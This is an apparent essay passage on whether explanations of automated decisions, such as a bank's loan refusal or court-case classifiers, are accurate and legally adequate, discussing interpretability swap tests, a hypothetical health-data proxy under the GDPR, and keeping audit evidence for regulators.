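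Lawyers can't judge whether an explanation of a model's decision is accurate by deciding whether it makes legal sense. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) concerns software meant to identify the passages a model relied on when classifying cases from the European Court of Human Rights. If a lawyer thinks a passage is irrelevant, the software may have picked the wrong one, or the model may have relied on something that no lawyer would consider.

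Research on how to fit explanation methods to the law hasn't solved these problems. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect the two fields fails to do so. In their 2024 paper, Fresz and colleagues concluded that existing methods didn't fully meet the requirements of European law. They considered the methods especially weak on correctness and on estimating how much confidence an explanation deserves.

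Even common explanation methods are rarely tested on people. State and colleagues cite surveys which found that researchers had evaluated only about a fifth of explanation methods with users. No published study seems to have given a circuit-level account to refused applicants, judges or auditors and measured whether they understood it or used it well. Górski notes that developers aim explanation methods mainly at technical staff, and this is true of attribution graphs.

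### What the circuit adds to "your debt was too high"

Suppose that after months of studying its network, the bank tells the applicant only, "Your debt was too high." A counterfactual search could have produced the same sentence in seconds. The sentence leaves out layers, features and swaps, which the applicant wouldn't want to hear about. Studying the network can add a check that the sentence correctly describes how the network reached its decision.

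Suppose the applicant's debt of 8 consists of 5 owed to a bank and 3 to a hospital. One network adds up the debts and subtracts 8. Another subtracts 5 for the bank loan and another 3 because it infers that the applicant is in poor health, which it does whenever a file contains a hospital bill or sick pay. Both networks give a score of 7, and both would have given 10 without the hospital bill. "With a debt of 5 you would have got the loan" is correct for both networks. But "your debt was too high" leaves out the second network's inference about health, which is important because the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on health data.

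An expert could tell the networks apart by finding the part that carries the 3-point deduction and replacing its value for the applicant with its value for someone who received sick pay but has no hospital debt. If the part represents hospital debt, the applicant's score rises to 10. If it represents an estimate of health, the score stays at 7 and the bank has to write a different letter.

A tester without access to the network could also find the problem by adding sick pay to the file of someone with no hospital bill, if she thought to try it. An applicant who only wants to know whether a smaller debt would have changed the result needs none of this.

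A swap accuracy of 0.90 is only an average, so before the bank vouches for its sentence, its expert should also run the swaps on the applicant's own file, with many different people as the source. She should test both the explanation the bank prefers and the one the applicant suspects, because more than one rule may pass. If the sentence comes from a program like the one Mahale used to turn circuits into statements, she also needs to test the sentence itself, because simplifying a true account of the circuit can make it false.

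Applicants can't do any of this themselves, and a convincing explanation may discourage them from asking anyone else to. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes research at University College Dublin on court rulings made with the help of AI. Explaining how the AI reached its decisions increased people's trust in the rulings and made them less likely to want to appeal against an unfavourable one. That is welcome if the explanation is true, but a false explanation that is equally reassuring could lead people to give up appeals they would have won.

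It would therefore make sense to give the applicant the sentence and keep the evidence for it in a file that an authority or a court's expert can examine. The file should contain the rule, the results of the swaps, the rival rules the expert tested and the settings she used. The authority could then repeat the test without having to explain it to the applicant.

The bank may not be able to produce such a file. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot pointed out that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. For example, a lender that buys its scores from an agency can't swap values inside the agency's network, so the agency would have to run the checks.
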